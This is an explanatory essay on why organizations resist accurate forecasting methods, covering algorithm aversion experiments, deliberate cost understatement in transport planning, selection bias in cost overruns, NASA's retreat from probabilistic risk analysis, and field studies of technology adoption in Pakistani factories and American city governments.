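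Dietvorst and colleagues tested how people respond to seeing a formula make mistakes. They use "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based forecasting rule, whether a simple formula or software. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how real MBA students had ranked in their class. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw their errors, some saw the formula's forecasts and errors, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the formula's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

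The formula was the better choice in every condition. In the studies that used the MBA task, its predictions correlated at 0.53 with the students' results, while the participants' predictions correlated at 0.16. But people who had seen the formula perform were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had watched the formula beat the human, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the formula's errors lowered people's confidence in it every time, but seeing the larger human errors lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that could test this.

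Seeing the formula perform also made people less willing to use it when the gap was wider, in a task about airline passengers where the human forecasts contained nearly twice as much error as the formula's. Dietvorst and colleagues note that some margin must be large enough to persuade people to use the formula, since nobody would abandon one that was always exactly right.

People may also judge a formula by the wrong standard. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes another study in which participants believed that an algorithm would outperform them but rejected it after learning that it usually fell short of their performance goal. Dietvorst's explanation is that people treat human judgment as the default. They ask whether the algorithm will meet a target when they should compare it with their own performance.

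*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, adds a reason why people resist fixed rules most where the future is hard to predict. People care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a small miss than about the difference between a large miss and a slightly larger one. Suppose a formula always misses the demand for a product by 10 units, while a manager is exactly right half the time and misses by 24 units otherwise. The manager's average error is 12 units, so the formula is more accurate on average. But if displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the formula causes about 3.2 units of displeasure each time and the manager only 2.4 on average, so people would prefer the manager.

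Preferring the manager to the formula for a single forecast is not necessarily a mistake, since someone may want a chance of being exactly right. For an organization that makes hundreds of forecasts, the average error matters more. Chicago Booth points out that a company that trusts people over a better formula, hoping for perfect forecasts, gets less accurate demand forecasts and may pay for unnecessary inventory.

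### Status and control

A manager may accept that a rule is more accurate and still worry about how using it looks, because someone who only adds up two scores may seem easy to replace. Kevin Nolan and two colleagues studied this fear in 2016. According to Neumann and colleagues' summary, standardized hiring practices made decision makers more concerned about what others would think and therefore more afraid of losing professional status, which made them less willing to use the practices. *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions*, by Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, uses Nolan's name for this fear, the "threat of technological unemployment".

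Managers have some reason to fear that using a rule will make others think less of them. In research that Dietvorst and colleagues cite, people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than for seeking it from another person. More evidence of the rule's accuracy won't persuade a manager who avoids it for this reason, unless that evidence also reaches the people whose opinion the manager fears. In the first of Neumann's surveys, only 3% of respondents mentioned their own status, but 24% said that others would not accept a rule. Some of that 24% may have been worried about their own status, which is harder to admit.

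A rule also takes away control. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) describe people as trading control over a decision for a better outcome. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, in *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*, measured how much the loss of control matters. In two experiments, 150 and 192 students predicted applicants' first-year university grades from their school grades, an admission test and a personal statement. They tried several procedures, including purely holistic judgment and a rule whose weights they set themselves, and imagined leaving the prediction to a statistical model they could not adjust.

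The students felt much less autonomy with the fixed model than with the rule whose weights they chose themselves, and they were less willing to use it. The difference in willingness was 0.54 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.81 in the second, a medium to large effect. The students only stated their intentions and had no job at stake. Professionals who have spent years developing their judgment may mind the loss of autonomy more.

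### What raises use, and what it costs

People dislike losing control, so researchers have tried giving some of it back. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Neumann and colleagues report that the adjusted predictions were also more accurate than those made by judgment alone. But in the student experiments, the unadjusted model always predicted better than the participants, whichever procedure they used.

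Limiting the size of adjustments reduces this loss. In the hiring example, C trails A by two points. If the manager may move any total by at most half a point, C can rise to 7.5 and A can fall to 8.5, so A still gets the job. Without a limit, the manager can hire C anyway, and the rule then makes no difference. Ryan and Sackett found that 41.8% of their respondents were already using this second arrangement.

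Decision makers are more willing to use a rule they designed themselves than one that somebody prescribes, but the evidence that such rules beat holistic judgment is mixed. In the student experiments, predictions with self-chosen weights were about as accurate as holistic ones. IOPS, a Dutch graduate school for psychometrics, summarizes Neumann's doctoral research as a whole more favorably, reporting that in three studies some autonomy made people more positive about algorithms and improved their decisions. Telling people which predictors are valid can help them choose better weights, though it helped only slightly in the student experiments.

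Another compromise loses less accuracy. The manager rates each candidate's overall suitability, and the rule adds that rating to the other scores with a fixed weight. In the example, A's total becomes 13.5 and both B and C get 12, so the manager's enthusiasm for C counts but doesn't put C ahead of A. According to Meijer and colleagues, this generally does not reduce accuracy unless the overall rating gets a high weight. It also gives decision makers a greater sense of control. Researchers have not yet tested directly whether people use this method more than free adjustment, or which of the two predicts better.

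When a company has many applicants, it can also use a rule to draw up the shortlist and leave the final choice to judgment. Most of the weak candidates are gone by then, so a poor final judgment does less damage.

Training has no such drawback. Neumann and colleagues describe an experiment in which a short educational video increased participants' use of a rule and the accuracy of their predictions. But according to the IOPS summary, the effect of training was short-lived and training alone is not enough. In both surveys, people who read academic journals or held an assessment license used rules more, but they may have been more interested in rules to begin with.

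### When people prefer algorithms

People are not generally averse to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The researchers measured how far people moved their estimates toward the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 120 has moved halfway. People preferred the algorithm's advice without knowing how the algorithm worked, although they gave too little weight to advice in general.

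The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues gave people advice that they could follow in part, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to use the formula for all their forecasts or none. Even in Dietvorst's studies, people who had not seen the formula perform trusted it more than the human forecaster, and the aversion appeared among those who had seen it fail. People also seemed more willing to choose the formula over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, although this comparison is between two separate experiments.

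Aversion is therefore most likely when a formula has a visible record of errors and would replace the decision maker's own judgment. Both conditions are common in organizations, which keep records and employ people for their judgment. Neumann and colleagues cite evidence that people with more professional experience rely less on algorithms, probably because they are overconfident, but in their own first survey years of experience made almost no difference.

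Nearly all of this research concerns individuals who want to be accurate. Dietvorst paid participants for good forecasts, and nobody in the experiments stood to gain from a bad one. Participants mostly decided alone, while many of the recruiters in Neumann's surveys decided in teams, where a colleague can veto the rule's recommendation. Some recruiters also wanted something other than the best candidate. In the first survey, 15% said they chose, or had to choose, people on grounds that are hard to state explicitly, such as personal liking or acquaintance. Being able to adjust a rule slightly or watching a training video won't make the rule attractive to such a recruiter, or to a project sponsor who needs a low cost estimate to win approval.

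## When a biased forecast helps win approval

In his 2006 paper, Flyvbjerg predicted that honest planners would welcome reference class forecasting but that planners who understate costs on purpose would not, because an accurate forecast would take away the advantage they want. His example is a manager who estimates the cost of an urban railway. Cities compete fiercely for national funds, and a city that corrects its forecast while the others don't will probably lose the money to one of them.

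The prediction about honest planners is too hopeful, since many of Dietvorst's participants rejected a better formula even though they were paid for accuracy. Giving people some control over the formula makes them less averse to it, but a planner who gains from an inaccurate forecast has a reason to refuse any accurate method. How much of the neglect of debiasing methods this incentive explains depends on how often planners deliberately understate costs.

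### Evidence of deliberate understatement

People who mislead a funder rarely admit it, but two groups of researchers persuaded some planners to talk. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi interviewed officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large British transport projects. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) quotes a local planner who said planners often know the real costs and know the budget is too low, but find it hard to tell the politicians, who are aware that a high cost reduces the chance of national funding. Another interviewee described approval as a test to pass: "You are in, when you are in." A project manager said most decent consultants reject obviously bad projects but have a financial interest in keeping doubtful ones going until they are approved.

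The planning scholar Martin Wachs had earlier found much the same among American transit planners. In 2013 he reviewed more than 25 years of research and concluded that the evidence increasingly pointed to deliberate misrepresentation, which he called a collective failure of professional ethics. Flyvbjerg also reports a conversation between a consultant and an engineer whose cost estimates were always too low. The engineer said that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

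These statements are admissions, so it is hard to doubt that some planners understate costs on purpose. They don't show how many planners do this, or how much of a typical overrun results from it. Flyvbjerg defines a lie as a statement intended to deceive. Among the conduct the interviewees describe, submitting a budget known to be too low fits that definition, but writing at length about a project's benefits because the client asked for it may not.

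Flyvbjerg's other argument rests on data that he and his colleagues collected on 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded estimates by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, and the overruns did not shrink over the 70 years covered. If poor data and crude models were to blame, he argues, the errors should scatter around zero and get smaller as the models improve. Optimism could produce errors in one direction, but he doubts that a whole profession could remain equally optimistic for 70 years without noticing. He concludes that strategic misrepresentation is the better explanation, because planners who understate costs deliberately would not become more accurate with experience.

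The argument fails if experts can go on making the same honest mistake. Kahneman and Lovallo raised this objection in a 2003 exchange with Flyvbjerg in the *Harvard Business Review*, questioning whether experts learn from their own errors, let alone from other people's. Large projects give experts little chance to learn. Many years can pass between a forecast and the final cost, and Park found that British departments had not kept the records of their older projects. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that both causes contribute.

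### Two cities compete for one grant

A small game makes Flyvbjerg's point about competing cities exact. Two cities want a national grant worth 30 to the winner. Each can state its true cost or understate it, and if both understate, they do so by the same amount. The government gives the grant to the city with the lower stated cost and tosses a coin if the stated costs are equal. A winner that understated its cost later suffers a penalty *F*, which could be a fine or damage to its reputation. The table gives a city's average gain.

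| | Rival is honest | Rival understates |
|---|---|---|
| City is honest | 15 | 0 |
| City understates | 30 − *F* | (30 − *F*) / 2 |

Against an honest rival, understating pays if 30 − *F* is more than 15, so if *F* is below 15. Against a rival that understates, an honest city never wins, so understating pays whenever *F* is below 30. This gives three cases:

- If *F* is below 15, understating is the best reply to any rival.
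- If *F* is above 30, honesty is the best reply to any rival.
- If *F* is between 15 and 30, each city does best by copying the other. Both being honest is stable, and so is both understating.

Suppose the penalty *F* is 20. Two honest cities gain 15 each on average, and two that understate gain 5 each, so both would be better off if both were honest. But if only one of two understating cities switches to an honest bid, its gain falls from 5 to 0. At this penalty, a city gains more on average by understating if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to understate. A manager who would rather be honest may therefore understate because other managers have done so in the past.

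With no penalty, each city gains 15 whether both are honest or both understate. They lose nothing by misleading the government together, so they have no reason to ask for reform. The government bears the loss, since it chooses projects and sets budgets using false figures.

More competition makes honesty harder to sustain. With ten honest cities, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning and an average gain of 3. A city that understates alone is certain to win and gains 30 − *F*, so honesty is stable only if the penalty is above 27. The penalty also has to be larger if investigators often fail to prove intent. If they succeed in one case out of four, a city expects to pay only a quarter of the penalty. In the game with two cities, the penalty must then be above 60 for honesty to be stable, and above 120, four times the value of the grant, for honesty to be the best reply to any rival.

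A city that adopts reference class forecasting on its own has in effect chosen to forecast honestly, and it gets nothing if a rival understates its costs. A bidder therefore has a strong reason not to debias alone, even if everyone who works for it values accuracy. An AI company racing a competitor to release a model may face a similar choice about whether to run a slow safety test.

A uniform uplift does not remove the reward for understating costs, even if the government requires the method of every bidder. Suppose one city honestly estimates its railway at 100 and the other states 80 for a railway that costs just as much. A 40% uplift raises the bids to 140 and 112, so the dishonest city still wins. Park found that British budgets came much closer to final costs once uplifts were compulsory, but this does not show that bidders had become more honest. Flyvbjerg's claim that the method bypasses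 deliberate bias by going straight to past outcomes is true of the average budget, but not of the choice between bidders who supply their own base estimates. He also recommends independent reviews, penalties for misleading forecasts, and making promoters carry the risk of their own figures. In the game, measures like these raise *F*.

### Overruns without deceit

Winning projects can overrun their budgets even if nobody has lied or been optimistic. Suppose two projects would each cost 100, but the planners can't know this. Each project's estimate is equally likely to be 80 or 120, so the estimates are right on average. The government picks the project with the lower estimate. The winning estimate is 120 only if both estimates are 120, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it is 80. The average winning estimate is (80 + 80 + 80 + 120) / 4 = 90, so the winning project overruns its estimate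 by 10 on average.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that this happens whenever uncertain estimates influence which projects go ahead. A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. Among projects, the effect grows with the number rejected. With three candidates in the example, the average winning estimate falls to 85, and seven winners out of eight go over budget. Honest errors may therefore scatter around zero across all estimated projects, as Flyvbjerg expects, but not across those a government selects and builds.

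To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau ran a simulation using 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true ones and added random errors that averaged zero. Then they selected the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. The selected projects overran their estimated costs by an average of around 15% when the typical error was about 30%, and by around 30% when it was 50%. The average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection from honest forecasts could account for many of them.

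The simulation works only if estimates influence decisions, which is uncertain. Some studies of Norwegian and Swedish road planning found little sign that the ratio of benefits to costs mattered. Eliasson and Fosgerau answer that cost by itself almost always matters, because money is scarce, and that officials have usually dropped many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate. They accept that deliberate deception occurs, and write that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but "cannot refute his conclusion".

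If honest selection explains most overruns, punishing them would be unjust. In the example with two projects, a penalty for going over budget would fall on three out of four winners, although none had misled anyone. The government would also be right to keep ranking projects by their estimates. In the Swedish simulation, even when the estimates had large errors, the selected projects had a much better average benefit-cost ratio than randomly selected projects would have had. But Flyvbjerg fears that if promoters distort their figures, the ranking favors whoever distorts most.

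### Data that could separate the explanations

Much of the evidence fits both sides. Deceit and honest selection both predict that overruns will be larger where competition is tougher and will persist for decades. Overruns would persist under honest selection because forecasters would have no bias to correct. Their estimates are already right on average across all the projects they assess, including those that nobody builds.

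Estimates for the losing projects would be more informative. In the example, where bidders are honest, the losing estimate averages 110 for a project that would have cost 100. If all bidders understate costs, the losing estimates are too low as well. Nobody learns what an unbuilt railway would have cost, but independent engineers could prepare detailed estimates for both winners and losers and compare them with the original bids. This would distinguish selection from bias, but not lies from optimism, because honest optimists also underestimate the cost of projects that lose. To tell those apart, researchers need to know what the planners believed. They could look for internal documents with a higher figure than the official one, or ask planners for private forecasts and pay them for accuracy.

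Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that needs only data from completed projects. Under certain assumptions, selection should make forecasts most overoptimistic for the projects with the worst actual results. Failing to find this pattern would count against selection, but finding it would not rule out deceit, because promoters of weak projects also have the most to hide.

Better data on when costs rise come from *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024), which followed the projects in Sweden's national plans from 2010 to 2022. Between a project's first appearance in the plan and its being ready for construction, its estimated cost rose by almost 60% on average. A minority of projects with enormous increases produced most of that average. The most common change was close to zero, and half of the projects rose by 20% or less. If planners routinely took a third off every estimate,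 we would expect the increases to be more alike. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was only 4% above the estimate at the government's final go-ahead.

The Swedish Transport Administration plans and builds all these projects, and Eliasson, who is affiliated with it, sees no particular reason for it to understate their costs. The agency's budget depends on national grants, not on the estimate for any one project. If so, early estimates can be far too low even when the people who prepare them gain nothing by it. Local interests do gain from low estimates, and the government sometimes orders a project into the plan before anyone has properly assessed it. The late estimates are accurate, but this is less reassuring than it looks because Sweden rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, so the real choice depends on the early figures.

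Eliasson argues that the cause hardly matters because the remedy is the same: assess more projects than the country can build and cancel those that turn out badly. In the bidding game, a government that cancelled the winner's project on discovering its true cost would penalize the winner by the full 30. But the cause does affect whether anyone adopts the remedy. Honest planners might readily accept it, while promoters who rely on low early estimates would have good reason to oppose it.

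### NASA and numerical risk estimates

Planners can also drop a method because of its results. In the 1960s, NASA tried probabilistic risk analysis on the Apollo program. In this method, analysts estimate how likely each part of a spacecraft is to fail and combine the estimates into the probability that the whole mission fails. It resembles mechanical prediction because an explicit calculation replaces an overall impression of safety. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reports that NASA at first accepted that such figures could help with decisions, but turned away from the method because the results were so pessimistic.

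Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, gives a more dramatic account, in which the analysts put the chance of success below 5% and NASA's administrator stopped the work because the numbers "could do irreparable harm". Jones, an engineer at NASA, took both details from *The Space Shuttle* (Bell and Esch, 1989), a magazine article published twenty years after the first Moon landing. The account in NASA's own handbook on the method is more cautious. An early edition introduced the story with the words "Legend has it". In the second edition, NASA wrote that early estimates for a round trip to the Moon were "disappointingly low (and suspect)" and that the agency became discouraged from making more for about two decades. The administrator's exact motive is not well documented, although the agency's retreat is.

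NASA had good reason to distrust the figures. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that analysts had entered cautious failure rates for each part when they should have entered average ones. These overestimates compound when a mission depends on many parts. Suppose a spacecraft has 100 parts that must all work, each with a 0.3% chance of failure. The mission succeeds 74% of the time. If the analysts assume a 3% chance of failure for each part, the calculated chance of success drops below 5%. Six Apollo crews landed on the Moon and came home, so the real risk must have been far lower than the analysts calculated.

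The obvious fix was to put better values into the calculation, but NASA relied mainly on qualitative reviews, in which engineers listed the ways each part could fail and marked the most critical ones. These reviews could find weak points but not show which contributed most to the danger. Within a few years, people at the agency were casually quoting failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million per flight without much justification. NASA had dropped a pessimistic figure because its inputs were poor, but it tolerated optimistic figures with hardly any inputs. This double standard suggests that part of the problem was that the pessimistic answer was unwelcome, and it is better evidence of that than the administrator's reported remark.

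The same thing happened with the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. Jones, again drawing on Bell and Esch, reports that before the shuttle was to carry plutonium, a study found that such rockets had failed in about 1 in 40 launches. NASA set this record aside and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that these figures had no quantitative justification. NASA officials argued that the record came from unmanned rockets and did not apply to a vehicle with a crew. They were taking an inside view and assuming the safety that the study was supposed to measure.

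In January 1986 a booster failed and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers and engineers held very different views of the risk.

| Source | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Early analyses using NASA experts' opinions | 1 in several thousand |
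| Working engineers, as reported by Feynman | about 1 in 100 |
| Study for the Galileo probe, after Challenger (ascent only) | 1 in 78 |
| First comprehensive analysis, 1995 | between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230 |
| Actual losses, 1981 to 2011 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

The loss of two shuttles in 135 flights is enough to reject management's risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight. If that estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. Two losses are too few to show which of the later estimates was best.

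In a later calculation cited by Paté-Cornell and Dillon, the risk analyst Stanley Kaplan showed that the shuttle's near misses before the 1986 Challenger accident could already have indicated a much higher risk than NASA's official estimates. Jones goes further than the evidence in calling the decision to abandon risk analysis the fundamental cause of the accident, on the grounds that the shuttle's designers accepted dangers they had never calculated. Engineers had known about the faulty booster seals for years and warned against launching in the cold, and the managers who overruled them might have disregarded a calculated risk too.

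NASA was slow to return to the method even after the accident. A National Research Council panel recommended using numerical estimates to decide which repairs mattered most. Meanwhile, NASA had reviewed its list of critical parts, which grew from 2,369 items to 4,686, too many to be of much help in setting priorities. Two trial studies then found that a few items accounted for most of the risk and that the earlier reviews had missed several important ways the shuttle could fail. Many people at NASA still resisted. Some thought a full analysis was too expensive and wanted to spend the money on strengthening the shuttle instead, and others thought the probabilities were too subjective to trust.

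Much of the pressure came from outside NASA. The agency had to pay for an independent analysis before it could launch Galileo, because the probe carried plutonium. Outside consultants did this study and the others up to 1995, and the administrator did not ask NASA's own experts to do one until 1996. The methods had also improved since Apollo, so outside pressure was not the only reason NASA returned to them.

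In the early 1990s, one of the consultants' studies examined the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. It found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure, so inspectors could check those first. It also traced part of the risk to insulation that broke off the external fuel tank and hit the tiles. Different NASA centers managed the tank and the tiles. In 2003, a piece of insulation from the tank struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return. The study covered the tiles, not the part of the wing that the insulation hit, so it is unknown whether acting on it would have saved the crew. The following year, eighteen years after Challenger, NASA (2004) issued procedural requirements for probabilistic risk assessment across its programs.

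## Who bears the cost of change inside an organization

A promoter who needs a low estimate has a reason to avoid an accurate one. But organizations with no funder to mislead also neglect methods that would save their owners money or bring in unpaid fines. Two field studies traced how this happens, one among soccer-ball makers in Pakistan and the other in American city governments. Neither concerns forecasting, but in both the researchers knew how well an innovation worked and could count who kept using it, which is rarely possible with a debiasing method.

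### A cutting tool that saved material

Most soccer balls combine 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons. A worker cuts the pieces from sheets of artificial leather by placing a metal die by hand and bringing down a press. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, don't fit together without gaps, so even experienced cutters waste 20 to 24% of a sheet when they cut pentagons. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, describe a die they invented that packs the pentagons more tightly. A cutter gets about 250 pentagons from a sheet with the traditional die and about 272 with the new one.

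They tested it in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes 30 million soccer balls a year. For the median firm, the new die reduces the cost of material for pentagons by about 7%. Pentagons use a third of the material, and material makes up about 45% of the cost of a ball, so total costs fall by 0.07 × 0.33 × 0.45, or about 1%, in an industry with profit margins of only about 8%. Even if cutters took twice as long over the pentagons and the firm paid them for the extra time, the median firm would save $413 a month. A typical firm that received the die free would recover its other costs in 22 days.

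In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and demonstrated it until each firm's own cutter got 272 pentagons from a sheet. Another 18 firms received $300 in cash, the price of the die, and 79 received nothing. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms had made more than 1,000 balls with the new die. One firm that had received nothing had also done so. It was among the largest in the city and had bought 32 of the dies itself.

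### Paid by the ball

Of the 18 firms that told the researchers why they were not using the die, 10 said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to work with it. More than 90% of firms paid cutters a fixed sum per ball, with nothing extra for saving material. Cutters have to place the new die more carefully, which slows them down, at least while they are learning.

Suppose pentagons take up a third of a cutter's time and the new die doubles that time. A batch that used to take three hours now takes four for the same pay, so the cutter's hourly earnings fall by a quarter. The loss is much smaller with practice. In later tests, cutters took 27% longer per sheet than was usual with the old die, but each sheet yielded more pentagons. By the same reasoning, their hourly earnings would fall by about 5%. Cutters could not have known this until they had used the die for a while.

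The owner kept everything the die saved. At the median firm, paying the cutter for twice the time would have cost less than a fifth of what the die saved in material. One owner said he added 100 rupees, about $1, to his cutter's pay for the day. Most owners did not change the piece rate. The large firm that had bought its own dies was unusual in paying its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus, so slower work did not directly reduce their pay.

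Owners also depended on cutters to tell them how well the die worked. One cutter told the researchers privately that he got 10 to 12 extra pieces from a sheet, but told his employer he got two to four. The owner asked him to cut a sheet on the spot, saw him get 275 pieces, and later adopted the die. The cutter misled his employer much as a project's promoter may mislead a ministry, but he did it to protect his existing wage.

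Atkin and colleagues use a simple model to explain why an owner would trust a cutter who has an obvious interest in the answer. In the model the two usually agree, because both want a tool that is faster and neither wants one that is slower and saves nothing. They disagree only about a tool that is slower but saves material. If the owner thinks such tools are rare, following the cutter's advice is sensible in general, even though it leads to the wrong decision here. The model is supported by an earlier innovation, a die that cut two pentagons at once and so made cutters faster, which firms began to use in 1994. All 14 owners who could recall its adoption said they had taken it up within six months, and 23 of 24 remembered no resistance.

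### A bonus for showing that the die works

In September 2013 the researchers ran a second experiment with the 31 of the original 35 firms that were still making soccer balls. They reminded the firms about the die and offered another demonstration. In 15 randomly chosen firms, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered a bonus of about a month's earnings to one cutter ($150) and one printer ($120), who also had to adjust to the new pattern. To earn the full bonus, the workers had to show the owner within a month that they could use the die well.

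Each group contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Of the 13 offered the bonus, five adopted the die within six months, although only eight had accepted the offer. None of the 13 that received only the reminder did so in that time, and one did in the next six months. The numbers are small, but the researchers calculated that no other random division of these firms would have produced a larger difference in the first six months. The evidence for a difference after a year is weaker.

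The researchers spent $320 per firm, including $50 for the owner's overheads, but this subsidy alone probably doesn't explain the rise in adoption. To test whether it could, they asked how high the cost of switching, including the owner's time and trouble, would have to be to deter a firm without the payment but not with it. At the median firm, the die saves $149 a month per cutter. At a 25% annual interest rate, the highest that owners reported, those savings are worth about $8,000 today, or $4,000 to an owner who gives the die an even chance of working. The subsidy would change this owner's decision only if switching cost between $4,000 and $4,320, and five firms out of 13 are unlikely to fall in such a narrow range. In simulations that gave owners these beliefs, the subsidy alone raised adoption by about one percentage point, compared with 32 points in the experiment. It came close to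 the real effect only if owners had thought there was a 1% chance that the die worked, which is hard to believe after a demonstration in their own factory.

The reminder cannot explain the result either, since both groups received it. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. The offer of money may have convinced owners that the researchers really believed in the die, though the researchers had already recommended it on many visits to every firm. The owners who were offered the bonus also heard about the conflict of interest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of paying the workers from the effect of telling owners why the workers objected.

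If a small payment was enough, owners could have made it themselves. Of 18 owners who explained why they had not, six said that workers would expect more such payments in the future. Others thought workers would see the payments as unfair, and some had never considered the idea. Cutters overwhelmingly said it was not their place to suggest a change in how the owner paid them. Pay also changed slowly. Ten of 24 firms did not change the head cutter's rate for 13 months, while prices rose by 8.4%. An owner who expects few useful inventions may reasonably decide that changing the pay scheme for one is not worthwhile.

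### Letters that worked and lapsed

The American study concerns a change that hardly anyone had a reason to resist. Between 2015 and 2019, cities worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British-based organization that uses behavioral science to improve government services. They wrote or rewrote letters, emails and text messages asking people, for example, to pay a fine or apply for a police job, and tested them in trials that randomly assigned people to different versions. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 of these trials in 30 cities to see whether the cities went on using the messages.

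The conditions for adoption were unusually good. City staff had helped design the messages, lawyers and communications staff had approved them, and the team presented the results to city leaders in plain language. The messages were cheap and, on average, raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%. But when the researchers contacted the departments two to six years later, cities had adopted a tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

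Before publishing the results, the researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics and members of teams like the Behavioural Insights Team, to predict them. The forecasters' average guess of 32% was close to the overall rate, but they did badly at predicting what would determine it. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) compare the predictions with the outcomes in a short brief. In the table, an effect is significant if chance alone would rarely produce it.

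| Type of trial | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Positive effect, not significant | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Positive and significant effect | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| Created a new message | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Changed an existing message | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

The forecasters expected cities to adopt messages with a significant positive result 36 percentage points more often than messages with a zero or negative one. The actual difference was five points, which could be due to chance. Cities adopted 38% of the messages with effects in the top third and 17% of those in the bottom third, but this difference could also be due to chance. Adoption was 55 points higher when the city had already been sending a similar message, five times the difference the forecasters expected. Government workers came closest, predicting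 22 points.

If a city already sends a yearly reminder about business taxes, someone has the job of sending it and can adopt the better wording by replacing the text. If the city first sent the letter as part of a trial, someone has to arrange to send it again. After trials of new messages, cities that didn't adopt the tested version almost always sent nothing. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organizational inertia, the tendency of an organization to return to its usual routine unless someone acts to change it.

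### Inertia or expense

New letters also cost money that no department has budgeted for. To separate this from inertia, the researchers compared paper messages with electronic ones, which cost almost nothing to send. The gap between new and existing messages was nearly the same for both, so postage and printing are unlikely to be the main cause. Staff time could still be a factor, because someone has to compile the recipient list and answer replies even for emails.

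The gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, and it grew slightly, to 60 points, when they also accounted for subject, effect size and staff seniority. Departments in the same city can still differ in ways the data do not capture. For example, better-run departments might be more likely both to send regular messages and to adopt improvements. Nobody assigned trials at random to new or existing messages, so this evidence is weaker than that from the Pakistani bonus experiment.

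Evidence was only weakly linked to adoption overall, but the link was much stronger when a trial changed an existing message. In those trials, cities adopted 90% of the versions with a significant positive effect and 45% of the others. Combined with the counts in the table, these rates show that cities adopted nine of ten clearly successful changes to existing messages, but only one of 23 clearly successful new messages. The groups are small, but officials seem to have paid attention to evidence when it was easy to act on, a pattern the overall average doesn't show.

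If cities had kept using every message that had a positive effect, and those messages had kept working equally well, the desired behavior would have risen by an average of 2.7 percentage points across all the trials, compared with 0.9 points from the messages they adopted. Cities also learned from 22% of the trials in other ways, such as by using similar wording elsewhere or running trials of their own. Such learning depended more on how well the message had worked than on whether it was new.

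Most staff who mentioned the results years later remembered them correctly, so forgetting does not seem to explain why cities didn't keep using the new messages. The researchers also asked officials what would most help a city keep using a successful message. Some had worked on successful trials that did not lead to adoption, and others came from cities outside the study. Both groups said priority from decision makers would help most, and rated reminders and stronger evidence as least helpful. One official explained that evaluation is an extra on top of people's regular jobs, and that employees drop it if it is "not part of what their manager expects them to do".

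Collins, in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, offers the more cynical explanation that running trials with behavioral scientists is fashionable, while putting the results into practice is hard and unglamorous. This fits the figures about as well as inertia does, since changing the wording of an existing letter takes hardly any work. The two explanations differ on what city leaders wanted. If they mainly wanted to be seen running trials, making the results easier to adopt would help less than DellaVigna and colleagues hope.

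### From factories and letters to forecasts

The Pakistani firms had split incentives because the cutter had to change how he worked while the owner gained. The cities mostly lacked a routine that would keep a new message in use. When incentives are split, the people who would have to use a method object to it from the start or play down its benefits. Where the problem is inertia, people may praise a method and still let it lapse when the pilot ends. Cities adopted 33% of messages when someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department and 19% when nobody was. This difference is consistent with a method depending on individuals when it has no routine, though it may be due to chance.

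In forecasting, the people who do the extra work are likely to be different from those who benefit. A project manager who uses reference class forecasting has to collect data on old projects and defend a higher estimate, while the benefit of a realistic budget goes largely to the treasury. The benefit can also come decades after the work. The British officials who would have had to keep records of old transport projects were unlikely to be the ones who later used them to make forecasts. At NASA, separate centers managed the shuttle's fuel tank and its tiles, so some of the benefit of better tank insulation would have gone to a different center from the one doing the work.

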